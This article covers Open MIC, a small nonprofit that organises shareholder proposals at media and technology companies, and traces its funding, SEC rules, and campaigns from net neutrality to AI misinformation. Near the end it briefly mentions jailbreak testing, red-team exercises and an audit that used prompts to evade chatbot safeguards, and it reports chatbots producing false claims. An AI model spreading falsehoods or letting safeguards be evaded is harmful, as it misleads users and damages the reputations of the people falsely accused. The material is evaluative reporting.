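# Open MIC: its history, funding and shareholder campaigns on technology and AI

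## Founding, leadership and funding

Open MIC, short for the Open Media and Information Companies Initiative, is a small nonprofit that organises investors to press media and technology companies over their effects on society. It began in 2007 and works in Canada and the United States. It describes its main tools as shareholder engagement "and other finance-focused strategies". For shareholder engagement, it finds people and institutions that already own stock in a company such as Alphabet or Amazon, gives them research, and helps them take a complaint to management, either in private talks or through a proposal on which every shareholder can vote. Open MIC argues to investors that harm a technology company does to society tends to end up costing its shareholders money.

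### How a shareholder proposal works

A shareholder proposal is a request of at most 500 words that a company prints in the papers it sends out before its annual meeting. All shareholders then vote on it. In the United States, Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives shareholders the right to have a proposal printed, though in 2026 the SEC planned to rescind the rule. Under the thresholds the SEC set in 2020, a shareholder qualifies by holding $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. Shareholders may not pool their stakes to meet these thresholds, and each may file only one proposal per meeting. The sums are tiny compared with the value of the companies, so a nonprofit with little money can use the rule.

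Resubmitting a proposal in a later year is harder. A company may exclude a proposal on much the same subject as one voted on in the past three years if support in the most recent vote was below a set threshold. That threshold is 5 percent if the subject went to a vote once in the past five years, 15 percent if it did so twice, and 25 percent if it did so three or more times.

Companies can also keep a proposal off the ballot the first time it is filed, on certain grounds. The most important of these for Open MIC is the ordinary-business exclusion, which lets a company omit a proposal about its day-to-day operations unless the subject raises a significant policy issue. Filers word their proposals with this exception in mind. The resolutions that Open MIC's investors sent to internet providers in 2009 called network management "a significant public policy issue" (Open MIC, 2009), a phrase probably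 meant for the SEC's lawyers as much as for other shareholders.

A company that wants to leave out a proposal must give the SEC its reasons. Usually it also makes a no-action request, which asks the SEC's staff to confirm that they will not object. Either side can still go to court after the staff answer, but for decades their answer settled most disputes. For the 2025–26 meeting season, the staff stopped giving their views on most of these requests, which left companies much freer to decide for themselves.

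Shareholder proposals are rarely binding, even when they win a majority. Corporate law leaves management to the board, so filers usually phrase their proposals as requests. A large vote can still embarrass directors, and those who ignore it may lose support when they stand for re-election.

At many media and technology companies, a majority is out of reach anyway because founders hold shares that carry more votes each than the public's, an arrangement known as multi-class shares. Suppose founders own 10 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes per share, and the public owns the other 90, with one vote per share. The founders then have 100 of the 190 votes. A proposal that two-thirds of the public supports gets 60 votes, or 32 percent, and fails. The independent vote, which excludes insiders, is 67 percent. The resubmission rule is also harder to satisfy at such a company, where a proposal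 needs 48 votes, more than half of the public's total, to reach 25 percent.

The Nathan Cummings Foundation filed a proposal to abolish the dual-class shares at News Corporation, Rupert Murdoch's media company. By the foundation's own count, holders of nearly two-thirds of the shares unaffiliated with the Murdochs voted against the board's view that Murdoch should keep his voting power and the chairmanship, but he kept both.

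### The 2007 launch

Michael Connor became Open MIC's executive director in April 2007, according to his profile at Business Ethics, the online magazine he edits. RightsCon's conference biography, *Michael Connor* (2018), says he "helped launch" the organisation, which implies that others were involved. Neither biography names them, and it is unclear who provided the first funding.

Open MIC's earliest allies that can be identified with confidence date from January 2009, almost two years after it started. That month, it announced that a coalition it had organised was filing resolutions with ten internet providers. The members were the New York City Pension Funds, the As You Sow Foundation and five investment firms: Trillium, Boston Common, Calvert, Domini and Harrington. Internet Governance Project's *Shareholder groups push ISPs for transparency on DPI use* (2009), a report from outside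 the coalition, also credits Open MIC with organising it. Most of the members come from socially responsible investing, the part of the fund business that screens or lobbies companies on ethical grounds. The pension funds held more than 10.5 million shares in the six companies where they took the lead. No media-reform group is on the list, though reformers may have helped found Open MIC.

That fits how Open MIC described itself at the time, as a media policy group working through "market-based solutions". Campaigners worried about media concentration or internet freedom then mostly appealed to Congress and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. Open MIC proposed to work through the companies' shareholders. It was founded on the premise that people want much the same things from the media as citizens and as investors, including competition, creativity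 and openness, so shareholders who protected their investments would also protect the public. That premise is convenient, and it is weakest where harmful practices are profitable.

Open MIC's "market-based" approach also involved government. Its *What We Do* lists comments to agencies and to Congress among its methods. To support its argument, the 2009 announcement cited the FCC's vote in August 2008 to punish Comcast for interfering with customers' file-sharing. Part of the case for shareholder pressure was therefore that regulators might act if the companies did not. Open MIC's current self-description no longer uses the term "market-based", though it remains in *Open MIC*, an undated profile by Tides, the charity that long housed the organisation.

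### Connor and Mocle

Connor's background was in business journalism. He was a staff reporter for The Wall Street Journal and then a correspondent and senior producer at ABC News, where his work won an Emmy. At Dow Jones, the Journal's publisher, he led the development of its television and multimedia business, helped start a pan-Asian business channel in Singapore and became the founding chief executive of its European counterpart in London. Both channels later merged with CNBC. According to Business Ethics, he also worked as a senior vice president on Cablevision's video-on-demand service and as a consultant to Disney. He had therefore worked inside the kind of company that Open MIC would later petition. He ran Open MIC for more than 18 years.

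On 15 December 2025 Open MIC (2025) announced that Audrey Mocle was taking over as executive director. Mocle, a lawyer in Toronto, had been deputy director since 2022. Before that she led the human rights programme at the Royal Bank of Canada and carried out human rights impact assessments for large companies, investigating how a business affects the rights of workers, customers and others. She has degrees in law and management from McGill University and in human rights from the London School of Economics. The announcement came shortly after the launch of Material Tech, Open MIC's information service for investors.

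Connor stayed on as senior adviser and project director. Open MIC's *Staff* names only the two of them. Open MIC does not state a headcount, so it may also have contractors or part-timers, but it appears to be a very small operation.

### A project inside a larger charity

Open MIC operates through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives money and handles administration for a project without its own charitable registration. Foundations make their grants for the project to the sponsor. According to Tides, the sponsor sets the money aside for the project and is responsible for ensuring that the project spends it on charitable purposes, typically for a fee. Global Impact's *Fiscal Sponsorship Services* (2024) lists a bank account and monthly financial reports among the services it provides to projects. With only two people, Open MIC benefits from having a sponsor handle the paperwork.

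For most of its history, Open MIC's sponsor was the Tides Center, a California charity that houses more than 160 projects. Its sponsors are now Global Impact, in Washington, and Global Impact Canada. The switch almost certainly happened between October 2024, when the Ford Foundation approved a grant for Open MIC with the Tides Center as the recipient, and 15 December 2025, when the announcement of Mocle's appointment named the new sponsors. Open MIC's *Partners* page still lists Tides, presumably because nobody has updated it.

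Open MIC's reason for moving is unclear. One guess is that it wanted a Canadian sponsor because its new director lives in Toronto. Global Impact was also taking on many projects at the time. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that its portfolio of sponsored projects grew fivefold and that it had 160 sponsorship clients in the year to June 2025. The Canadian arm is much smaller. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Global Impact Canada* lists three sponsored projects and a standard charge of 6 percent on amounts up to $2 million for clients that pay no monthly retainer. On $150,000 that would be $9,000 a year, but Open MIC's actual terms are not public.

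This arrangement makes it very hard to find out what Open MIC spends. A US charity of any significant size files a yearly tax return, Form 990, showing its income, its spending and the pay of its top staff. A sponsored project doesn't file its own return, because its money is included in the sponsor's. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that tracks nonprofits, points out that the form has no mechanism for disclosing sponsorship. Audited accounts don't help either. Tides' *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) combine five legal entities, and Global Impact reports $66.8 million of spending on sponsored programmes as a single figure.

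Open MIC doesn't publish a budget either. Many small nonprofits work the same way and none of this is improper, but it is a little awkward for an organisation that asks companies to publish reports about themselves.

### Who pays for it

Records from two funders document part of Open MIC's funding. The Ford Foundation, one of the largest private foundations in the United States, lists eight grants for Open MIC, beginning in 2010. The Park Foundation, a family foundation in Ithaca, New York, lists four smaller grants in *Grants Awarded*. All twelve went through the Tides Center.

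| Funder | Approved | Amount | Period | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | April 2010 | $50,000 | April 2010 – March 2011 | Reporting framework for media responsibility |
| Ford Foundation | January 2011 | $175,000 | January 2011 – December 2012 | Reporting framework for media responsibility |
| Ford Foundation | January 2013 | $150,000 | January 2013 – December 2014 | Reporting framework for media responsibility |
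| Ford Foundation | January 2017 | $180,000 | January 2017 – December 2018 | Equity, privacy and diversity in media companies |
| Ford Foundation | April 2019 | $204,500 | March 2019 – February 2021 | Equity, privacy and diversity in media companies |
| Ford Foundation | April 2021, increased August 2022 | $250,000 | March 2021 – February 2023 | Equity, privacy and diversity in media and technology companies |
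| Ford Foundation | March 2023 | $300,000 | March 2023 – February 2025 | Equity, privacy and diversity in media and technology companies |
| Ford Foundation | October 2024 | $300,000 | January 2025 – December 2026 | Equity, privacy and diversity in media and technology companies |
| Park Foundation | 2021 | $45,000 | 12 months | General operating support |
| Park Foundation | 2022 | $50,000 | 12 months | General operating support |
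| Park Foundation | 2023 | $50,000 | 12 months | General operating support |
| Park Foundation | 2024 | $50,000 | 12 months | General operating support |

Ford's grants total $1,609,500 and Park's $195,000. The Ford figure for 2021 combines an initial $200,000 with a $50,000 increase the following year. Ford labels all its grants "core support", which usually means money the recipient can spend as it sees fit, including on salaries and running costs.

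None of the eight Ford grants covers 2015 or 2016. Ford may have stopped funding Open MIC for those two years, or its online listings may be incomplete. Park gave the Tides Center a $40,000 media grant in 2020 with no project named. It may have been for Open MIC, which received a similar amount from Park the next year, but Tides houses many projects and the grant could have been for another.

Averaged over each grant's term, Ford's support grew from $75,000 a year in 2013–14 to $150,000 a year from 2023 on. Ford and Park together gave Open MIC about $200,000 a year in 2023 and 2024, about three-quarters of it from Ford. That would pay for perhaps one or two experienced people in New York or Toronto, though other funders may have given money as well.

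The Ford Foundation also changed how it described its grants. Until 2014 it was funding a "reporting framework for media responsibility", a common set of measures that shareholders and others could use to judge how well a media company behaves. From 2017 it described the work as promoting equity, privacy and diversity in publicly held media companies, in cooperation with the companies and their investors, and no longer mentioned the framework. In 2021 it widened "media companies" to "media and technology companies".

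Open MIC's interest in technology predates that last change. In 2009, a year before the first Ford grant on the list, the coalition was already asking telephone and cable companies how they inspected their customers' internet traffic. Grant descriptions tend to lag behind an organisation's work, in this case by a long time.

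## How Open MIC works through shareholders, and its campaigns before AI

### The argument to investors

Open MIC gives investors two reasons to care about the harm a technology company does. The first is the risk to the company's own shares. On its website, it argues that companies face "legal, reputational, financial, and regulatory risk" for enabling racism online, election interference, censorship and mass surveillance. They can be sued, fined or subjected to new rules, and they can lose customers and staff. *Apple Shareholders Reject Company Recommendation and Vote for Transparency on Concealment Clauses*, written by Open MIC and the investment firm Nia Impact Capital, cites Pinterest as an example. Pinterest had used legal agreements to keep employees quiet about mistreatment, and it faced a $22.5 million settlement in a gender discrimination case.

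That argument fails when a company does harm and gets away with it. The second argument is meant for such cases. Its fullest statement is *Comments of Open MIC* (Floberg and Connor, 2022), which Open MIC's advocacy director and its executive director wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, when it was considering rules on the commercial use of personal data. They point out that a company that handles data carelessly doesn't pay the full cost. Victims of identity theft may lose money, time and access to credit, and the company that leaked their details rarely compensates them. The victims then have less to spend at other businesses and may work less well for their employers. Most shareholders in those other businesses are the same pension funds and asset managers that own the careless company.

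Suppose a fund owns 1 percent of every listed company, and a data practice raises one company's profits by $100 million but cuts the combined profits of the rest by $150 million. The fund gains $1 million and loses $1.5 million, so it should want the practice to stop, while someone who owns only the first company should want it to continue. Investors call this idea universal ownership, and they first applied it to pollution.

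The second argument is better for a pension fund because it holds even if the harmful practice is profitable. It is less useful in a meeting with management, because Floberg and Connor accept that privacy rules may reduce some companies' immediate profits, and the directors of those companies are unlikely to find that persuasive. The argument also counts harm to people only to the extent that it affects the profits of other companies in the portfolio.

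It is an open question whether savings elsewhere in a portfolio would make up for lower profits at the largest technology companies. Floberg and Connor cite an estimate by the asset manager Schroders that US listed companies' earnings would fall by 55 percent if they had to pay for the social costs they create. But that figure covers social costs of every kind and doesn't separate out privacy, and Floberg and Connor don't estimate what data practices cost a typical portfolio. The largest technology companies also make up a big part of any market-wide fund, so the savings elsewhere would have to be large.

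The comment acknowledges the limits of shareholder pressure. Founders can outvote all other shareholders at many technology companies, and many data brokers aren't publicly traded. Almost every industry now collects personal data, and Floberg and Connor call the problem "too vast and too broad for targeted shareholder actions alone". Open MIC therefore also lobbies regulators.

### Who does what

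Open MIC begins a campaign with research. It says it follows the lead of "frontline communities", the people a technology affects most directly. It also consults researchers, elected officials and grassroots organisers, then looks for a shareholder willing to file a proposal.

The filers are mostly asset managers acting for their clients, along with foundations, public pension funds and Catholic religious orders. Open MIC brings them together and helps draft the proposals. The filer puts its name to the proposal and decides whether to withdraw it. In the net neutrality campaign described below, Jonas Kron of Trillium Asset Management argued with AT&T's lawyers before the SEC and then presented the proposal at the annual meeting. Trillium's clients included Mike D of the Beastie Boys. Open MIC says in *Shareholder Vote on Network Neutrality Surpasses Critical Threshold at AT&T Meeting* that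 it "helped formulate" the resolutions.

Open MIC has occasionally filed shareholder proposals in its own name. According to Open MIC's *Campaigns*, it filed one at Interpublic, the advertising group that owned the data broker Acxiom, over the risk that police would seek data about people's reproductive health. It withdrew the proposal after Interpublic published a statement on how Acxiom handles data.

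After shareholders file a proposal, they usually talk with the company. Many companies would rather promise something than face a vote, but a deal can also follow a vote. Azzad Asset Management, working with Open MIC, filed a proposal asking Apple to explain why it removed apps from its store, particularly in China. The proposal won nearly 32 percent of the vote. Azzad's coalition filed again for 2023 and withdrew the proposal after Apple pledged to publish the number of removals and the reasons for them.

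If there is no deal, Open MIC campaigns for votes. It writes to other investors, sometimes in letters filed with the SEC, and holds webinars. In 2023 it ran online advertisements urging Amazon's shareholders to back a proposal filed by Investor Advocates for Social Justice (IASJ), which represents religious investors, on behalf of a Baptist mission society. Alongside these campaigns, it sends comments to regulators, often co-signed by investors.

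Several organisations share the work, so it is hard to tell how much of any result is due to Open MIC, though somewhat easier to tell whether the campaign as a whole changed what a company did.

### Internet providers, 2009

In 2008 two internet providers, CenturyTel and Knology, worked with NebuAd, an advertising company that chose ads for their customers based on the websites they visited. Customers who objected had to opt out, but many didn't know they were enrolled. Congress investigated. Deep packet inspection, which lets a provider look inside its customers' traffic, also raised concern.

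In January 2009 the coalition that Open MIC had organised sent its resolutions to ten providers: AT&T, CenturyTel, Charter, Comcast, EarthLink, Embarq, Knology, Qwest, Sprint Nextel and Verizon. It asked each board to report on how the company's network management affected the public's expectations of privacy and free expression.

Open MIC published the results in *Internet Issues Achieve Breakthrough Shareholder Votes*. Trillium's proposal at CenturyTel won 30.49 percent of the vote, and the New York City Pension Funds' proposal at EarthLink won 9.25 percent. Knology agreed to revise its privacy policy, and the pension funds withdrew their proposal there. Six other companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Comcast, fought to keep the proposal off the ballot. Open MIC gave no result for Embarq.

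Thirty percent is a lot for a first attempt. CenturyTel's dealings with NebuAd may explain why the proposal did so much better there than at EarthLink. Connor argued that even the lower figure was promising, because a campaign for companies to disclose their political spending had averaged 9.1 percent in its first year, 2004, and 52 large companies had since agreed to its demands. That is a fair reason not to dismiss a small vote, but it doesn't show that small votes usually lead to success, because Connor chose a campaign that had succeeded.

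Open MIC reported only one change by a company, Knology's agreement to revise its policy. The shareholders withdrew their proposal in return, so the proposal probably had some effect, though Knology had just been through a congressional investigation and had good reason to revise the policy anyway. It is unclear whether CenturyTel or EarthLink ever produced the report.

### Net neutrality, 2009–2014

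Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should treat all traffic equally, without blocking, slowing or speeding up any of it for commercial reasons. Open MIC and its partners spent three years trying to get the subject onto a shareholder ballot.

The obstacle was the ordinary-business exclusion, under which SEC staff let AT&T leave out a proposal on the subject in 2009. The next year, staff let it leave out a request for a report on its net neutrality position, and did not consider net neutrality a significant social policy issue (SEC, 2010). For 2011, the shareholders went further and asked AT&T to commit publicly to running its wireless network on neutral principles, without favouring or slowing any data because of its source, owner or destination.

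In the correspondence published with the decision by SEC (2011) staff, Kron argued that the public debate had been intense for at least three years, and pointed to AT&T's own part in it. AT&T's lawyers replied that the company's interest was no surprise, "precisely because" the matter was part of its ordinary business. By that reasoning, shareholders would have less say on an issue the more it mattered to their company. The lawyers made a stronger argument against the new wording, saying that a fixed commitment would limit how AT&T dealt with congestion and security, which shareholders were in no position to judge. The staff sided with AT&T, accepting that public attention was growing but not that net neutrality had become "a consistent topic of widespread public debate".

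The following month, two Democratic senators, Al Franken and Ron Wyden, urged the SEC's commissioners to overrule their staff (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Sens. Franken, Wyden to SEC*, 2011). In December 2011 the Nathan Cummings Foundation filed proposals again at AT&T, Verizon and Sprint, and Trillium and a community of Benedictine nuns filed at AT&T. This time, in letters dated 10 and 13 February 2012, the staff refused to let the companies exclude the proposals, citing "sustained public debate over the last several years" (CCH, *SEC Staff Reverses Position on Net Neutrality Shareholder Proposals*, 2012).

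The reversal is the campaign's clearest achievement. Most of the debate that persuaded the staff took place in Congress, in the press and at the FCC. But the staff rule only on proposals that someone has filed, so the reversal also depended on shareholders who kept filing after three refusals.

The first votes showed little support. The net neutrality proposal at AT&T won 5.9 percent in April 2012, on a preliminary count. Open MIC announced that the proposal had passed a "critical threshold", meaning the 3 percent then needed to file it again. Engadget's *AT&T stockholders vote down net neutrality proposal* (2012) called the margin of defeat "pretty stunning". The same request at Verizon won 7.9 percent that May, according to Trillium Asset Management's *Network Neutrality On Wireless Networks* (2012).

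For 2013, the filers at Verizon replaced their demand for a commitment with a request for a report on how the company was responding to public, regulatory and competitive pressure over net neutrality. Open MIC's *Open Internet Proposal at Verizon Wins 24.1% of Shareholder Votes* records that support tripled to 24.1 percent. In May 2014 the same request won 26.4 percent, which Open MIC's *Open Internet Proposal at Verizon Wins $30.6 Billion of Shareholder Vote* valued at $30.6 billion in shares. Open MIC attributed the jump to concern about business risks and about Verizon's lawsuit against the FCC's net neutrality rules. The softer wording probably mattered at least as much, since a large fund can vote for a report without dictating how Verizon runs its network. Both changes happened at the same time, so the vote totals can't show how much each contributed.

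There is no sign that the votes changed how AT&T or Verizon behaved. Change came through regulation in February 2015, when the FCC adopted strict net neutrality rules that President Obama had publicly supported. Fortune (2015) quotes Obama thanking the more than 4 million people who had sent the agency comments. A group of investment firms and foundations had also asked for such rules, as Open MIC's *Net Neutrality* notes, but theirs was one submission among millions. In 2017 the FCC proposed undoing the rules. Twenty investors with about $190 billion in assets objected, but the agency repealed the rules that December.

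### Microsoft's human rights assessment

In June 2021 a Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, filed a proposal at Microsoft through IASJ. Open MIC helped write it. The order asked for an independent report on whether Microsoft was following its human rights policy when dealing with government agencies. The filers were worried about Microsoft's work for US immigration enforcement and the military, and about the Domain Awareness System, a surveillance network of cameras and number-plate readers that Microsoft had built for the New York police.

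Microsoft agreed in October, and the order withdrew the proposal before the annual meeting. Open MIC's *Facing Investor Pressure, Microsoft Agrees to Publish Independent Human Rights Impact Assessment* describes the deal, under which the law firm Foley Hoag would consult affected communities, keep editorial control and publish the assessment in 2022. In *Microsoft to commission human rights review in deals with law enforcement, government* (Bass, 2021), Connor said Open MIC had made similar requests of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Alphabet but had not received a positive response or won a vote.

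The shareholders expected the agreed review to cover at least 16 contracts with the immigration and border agencies. But a week after the deal became public, Microsoft said in *Taking on human rights due diligence* (2021) that it had not promised to review every contract or to ban sales to governments.

Microsoft also delayed the report, first from late 2022 to March 2023 and then to the end of June. Open MIC (2023) complained in May that the deadline for filing new proposals was 29 June, so shareholders who disliked the report might have no time to respond. Because they had withdrawn the original proposal, they had little leverage until the next filing season.

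In June, Foley Hoag's team published *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (Smith, Hart and colleagues, 2023). They had interviewed more than fifty people, but they examined no individual contracts and, at Microsoft's urging, left out the military. They found no evidence that Microsoft itself "causes human rights harms". They concluded that in most cases Microsoft supplies a general platform on which others build, which weakens its responsibility for what they do. Where Microsoft's consultants had helped to develop a product, as with the New York police, they concluded that the company had at least a duty to reduce the harm. They recommended that Microsoft be more open, strengthen its human rights team and write clearer human rights expectations into its contracts.

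Open MIC called the results "extremely disappointing", though it supported the recommendations. It objected mainly to how the lawyers had assigned responsibility. Under the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, a company may cause a harm, contribute to it, or be linked to it through a business relationship. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should help put it right, while one that is only linked to it should use whatever influence it has to prevent more. Smith and colleagues found the principles unclear on how to distinguish these categories, and concluded that Microsoft was at most linked to harms arising from Azure, its cloud service.

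Open MIC's *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector* pointed out that the UN human rights office had published guidance for technology companies on this question, and that the lawyers had cited none of it. Under the guidance, a company contributes to a harm if its design, marketing or sales decisions made the harm more likely, and one factor is whether it knew or should have known of the risk. The criticism is serious, but it doesn't prove that Microsoft contributed to any particular harm, and Open MIC claimed only that the lawyers might have reached a different conclusion.

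This campaign has the best evidence of cause and effect of any that Open MIC ran before its work on AI. Smith and colleagues state that Microsoft commissioned the assessment in response to the shareholder resolution. Employees had also been protesting against some of the same government contracts, which may have made Microsoft more willing to agree. It is much less clear whether the assessment changed what Microsoft sells, or to whom. Shareholders later raised much the same problem, asking for a report on how well the company prevents customers from misusing its cloud and AI products. That request won 26.34 percent of the votes cast, according to the *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation* from the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an international investor network.

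### Employees' non-disclosure agreements, 2022

Open MIC's highest votes came from a campaign about employment contracts. For the 2022 shareholder meetings, it joined Earthseed, Whistle Stop Capital and the Minderoo Foundation in a coalition against "concealment clauses", their term for agreements that stop workers from talking about harassment, discrimination or other unlawful conduct. Shareholders asked companies to report on the risks of using them.

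Nia Impact Capital's proposal on concealment clauses passed at Apple in March 2022 with 50.04 percent of the vote, according to PRI's *Risks Associated with Use of Concealment Clauses at APPLE INC*. The investment firm Clean Yield filed the IBM proposal, which won 64.7 percent, according to the firm's *Concealment Clauses Proposal Earns 64.7% Support from IBM Shareholders* (2022). Open MIC reports 69 percent support at Twitter and 62 percent of the independent vote at Meta, where insiders' shares defeated the proposal.

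Apple did what its shareholders asked. *Our Commitment to an Open and Collaborative Workplace* (Apple, 2022) cites the vote and describes a review by outside lawyers covering places where about 96 percent of the company's staff work. The lawyers found a limited number of provisions that people could reasonably read as restricting such speech. Apple judged the risk to itself to be low, but promised not to enforce those provisions and to improve their wording.

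The vote almost certainly led to that report, but Apple also faced much other pressure. The Irish Times' *Apple to end employee gagging clauses after activist campaign* (2022) describes a workers' movement called Apple Together, a former engineer who broke a non-disclosure agreement to speak to the press, and eight state treasurers who asked the SEC to investigate. California had also restricted such clauses by law. In January, two months before the vote, Apple had already begun putting California's protective language into separation agreements across the United States.

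IBM apparently published a report, since one investor cited it as a reason to oppose what looks like a follow-up proposal. PRI records 33.10 percent support for that proposal. According to its text, posted by ICCR, a coalition of mostly religious investors, IBM still used such clauses in legal settlements and exit agreements. It is unclear what Twitter did. Elon Musk took the company private in October 2022, after which it had no public shareholders.

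Open MIC overstates the effect of these votes when it claims that they have freed hundreds of thousands of workers to speak about what happened to them. The votes were advisory and concerned only requests for reports, and the promise not to enforce the clauses was Apple's alone.

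## How Open MIC came to work on AI

Open MIC gradually began working on AI through two older complaints. It objected that technology companies sold surveillance tools to governments without checking what the governments would do with them, and that social media platforms made money while spreading falsehoods and hatred.

### Surveillance and facial recognition, 2020–2022

In 2020 the Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, a Catholic order, filed a proposal at Amazon with IASJ and eight co-filers from ICCR. They wanted an independent review of Amazon's customer due diligence, the checks a company makes on who buys its products and for what purpose. They feared that customers were using Amazon's cloud services and other technology for mass surveillance and violence. According to Open MIC, which supported the filing, Amazon tried and failed to keep the proposal off the ballot. The Baptist mission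 society made much the same request in its 2023 proposal, for which Open MIC bought advertisements.

Both proposals rest on the idea that a technology company is partly responsible for what its customers do. Open MIC used the same idea in the campaign for Microsoft's human rights assessment, and later applied it to the makers of chatbots.

Microsoft paused sales of facial recognition software to police in 2020. Open MIC objected that the company had made no such promise about other government buyers, such as US immigration enforcement. In 2021, Open MIC promoted two shareholder proposals at Microsoft on facial recognition and lobbying. It also accused Microsoft of spending its $9.5 million annual lobbying budget on fighting a bill to ban discriminatory facial recognition. Microsoft can't have spent the whole budget on that bill, since a company of its size lobbies on many subjects.

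The lobbying proposal asked Microsoft's board to explain publicly how the company's lobbying fitted its stated principles on AI, human rights and racial justice. This framing was shrewd because even a shareholder with no opinion on facial recognition could want Microsoft's lobbying to match its principles. The filers withdrew the proposal in 2022 after Microsoft agreed to disclose more about its lobbying positions and how they matched its policies. The agreement did not require Microsoft to change its lobbying.

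Meanwhile, Open MIC was pursuing its complaint about social media. In 2020 it worked with the investment firm Arjuna Capital on proposals for Alphabet and Facebook to nominate a director with expertise in civil or human rights. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, it publicised proposals at Home Depot and the advertising group Omnicom about whether the companies' advertising budgets were helping to pay for disinformation and white supremacy online.

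Alphabet gave a board committee formal oversight of civil and human rights in 2020, though it is unclear whether shareholders played any part in the decision. In October 2025 it removed the wording that assigned this oversight, according to a Canadian investor group's proposal printed in Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). The board replied that its committees' broader duties already cover such risks.

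### Taser drones and a call for regulation, 2023

Open MIC's first proposal aimed at a particular AI product went to Axon, which makes Taser stun guns. Axon had proposed AI-assisted drones armed with Tasers for use in schools and other public places. Open MIC asked it to abandon the idea and accused its leaders of ignoring the company's own safeguards. Open MIC's proposal won nearly 14 percent of the independent vote in 2023.

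Open MIC considered that a strong first result, though it was well below the support its generative AI proposals won over the following year. The wording may be part of the reason, since Open MIC asked Axon to give up a product, whereas most of its other AI proposals have asked for a report or a review. Support in the net neutrality campaign had followed the same pattern.

In July 2023 Open MIC and several investors sent a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that advises the president on communications policy. They argued that investors need to be able to trust AI and the companies that build it, and that this would require government guardrails. Open MIC had made a similar argument to the FTC about personal data seven months earlier.

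### The generative AI proposals, 2023–2024

Arjuna Capital led a proposal on generative AI for Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2023, and Azzad Asset Management, the campaign group Ekō and Open MIC co-filed it. They asked Microsoft to report every year on the risks it created by helping to produce or spread misinformation and disinformation through AI. The report was to cover risks to the company's finances and operations and to public welfare, the steps Microsoft planned to take in response, and how well those steps worked. Krist Novoselic, the former Nirvana bassist, presented the proposal, which won just over 21 percent of the vote. The filers then made the same request to Meta and Alphabet for their 2024 meetings.

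Open MIC centered its case on the more than 60 elections worldwide that year. It argued that chatbots make things up unpredictably and let malicious people produce believable lies faster and target them more precisely. It said companies that release such products without proper safeguards risk lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations, and that their voluntary promises were too weak to prevent this.

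The campaign combined two problems that need different remedies. If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong polling date, the company has to make it more accurate. Greater accuracy wouldn't stop a propagandist from using it to write a thousand fake news stories, so the company also has to detect and stop misuse. Combining the two problems probably widened the proposal's appeal, but it also made it harder to say what a satisfactory report would contain.

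All three boards opposed the proposal. Open MIC replied to Alphabet's board in a letter to other shareholders, which it filed with the SEC in May 2024. Arjuna Capital wrote a similar letter at Meta. Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote, backed the proposal at both companies. It failed at both because insiders had extra votes, although it won a majority of the independent vote at Meta.

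Microsoft published its first *Responsible AI Transparency Report* in May 2024, between its own vote and the other two. Open MIC reviewed the report at length and liked parts of it, especially a case study of Microsoft Designer, an app that generates images. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had found that the app produced harmful content in 12 percent of test scenarios. Microsoft adjusted the safety settings and reduced the figure to 3.6 percent.

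Open MIC complained that little else in the report was like that. Microsoft disclosed that employees had flagged more than 300 potentially sensitive uses of its AI in 2023, but not what the dangers were or how many of the warnings its leaders upheld. It described how it looks for jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards, but not how often they succeed. It covered misinformation only in general terms. Arjuna, Ekō and Open MIC wanted figures that outsiders could compare from year to year, so they filed the proposal again in July 2024.

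These are fair objections from anyone trying to judge whether the safeguards work. Open MIC is less convincing when it hints that the vote led to the report. It notes that Microsoft published the report after the vote, but concedes that Microsoft never presented it as a response. Microsoft had promised an annual report of this kind in July 2023, five months before the vote, alongside the voluntary AI commitments it made at the White House. The vote may still have affected what went into the report.

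### The 2026 proposal at Alphabet

Vancity Investment Management, a firm in Vancouver, filed the next version at Alphabet with Open MIC's support. Vancity asked for a third-party assessment of what more Alphabet could do to limit the spread of false information, with a summary for shareholders. Open MIC had asked Microsoft for an outside assessment in 2021, and its disappointment with the report Microsoft wrote about itself may have encouraged a return to that approach.

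The supporting statement is about generative AI and lists lawsuits against Google in Delaware, Washington DC, Minnesota and Brazil. It also describes how Google removed its Gemma model from one of its platforms in October 2025, after a US senator said the model had invented criminal allegations about her.

The formal request, however, does not mention AI. It covers "false information on the platform" and suggests that Alphabet look for ways to "detect and eliminate" it. Taken literally, that wording would include videos and web pages made by people. In 2020 Open MIC had supported a proposal from Azzad asking Alphabet to disclose more about what it removes at governments' request, out of concern for free expression. An investor could reasonably support both proposals, but to remove more falsehoods Alphabet would have to make more decisions about what is false, and the 2026 proposal gives no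 guidance on how to make them.

Alphabet's board did not raise that problem, but argued that an outside assessment was unnecessary because the company already does enough. It cited the AI principles the company has published since 2018, a set of tests for factual accuracy, and SynthID, an invisible watermark for AI-generated content. It also described more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which the company's own testers tried to make its AI misbehave. Most of this reply describes the company's efforts, and the board gave no error rate for any product. It also did not mention AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, though the filer had pointed out that two billion people use them each month.

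#### The 17 percent figure

Open MIC cited an error rate for Google's AI search summaries that had been measured on Google's chatbot, Gemini. In the proposal, Vancity correctly reported NewsGuard's finding that the chatbot spread false claims nearly 17 percent of the time. Open MIC's press release announcing the filing, *AI and Misinformation* (2026), applied the figure to Google's "Gemini search overview". After the meeting, Open MIC's *Google's AI Misinformation Risk* applied it to AI Overviews by name.

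The figure comes from NewsGuard's (2025) audit of ten chatbots that August, which did not include AI Overviews. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims that are already circulating and put each one to the chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a prompt meant to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for evading safeguards. Gemini's exact score was 16.67 percent, according to the technology news site The Decoder, which works out to five failures in 30 prompts. Only Anthropic's Claude did better, and the average was 35 percent.

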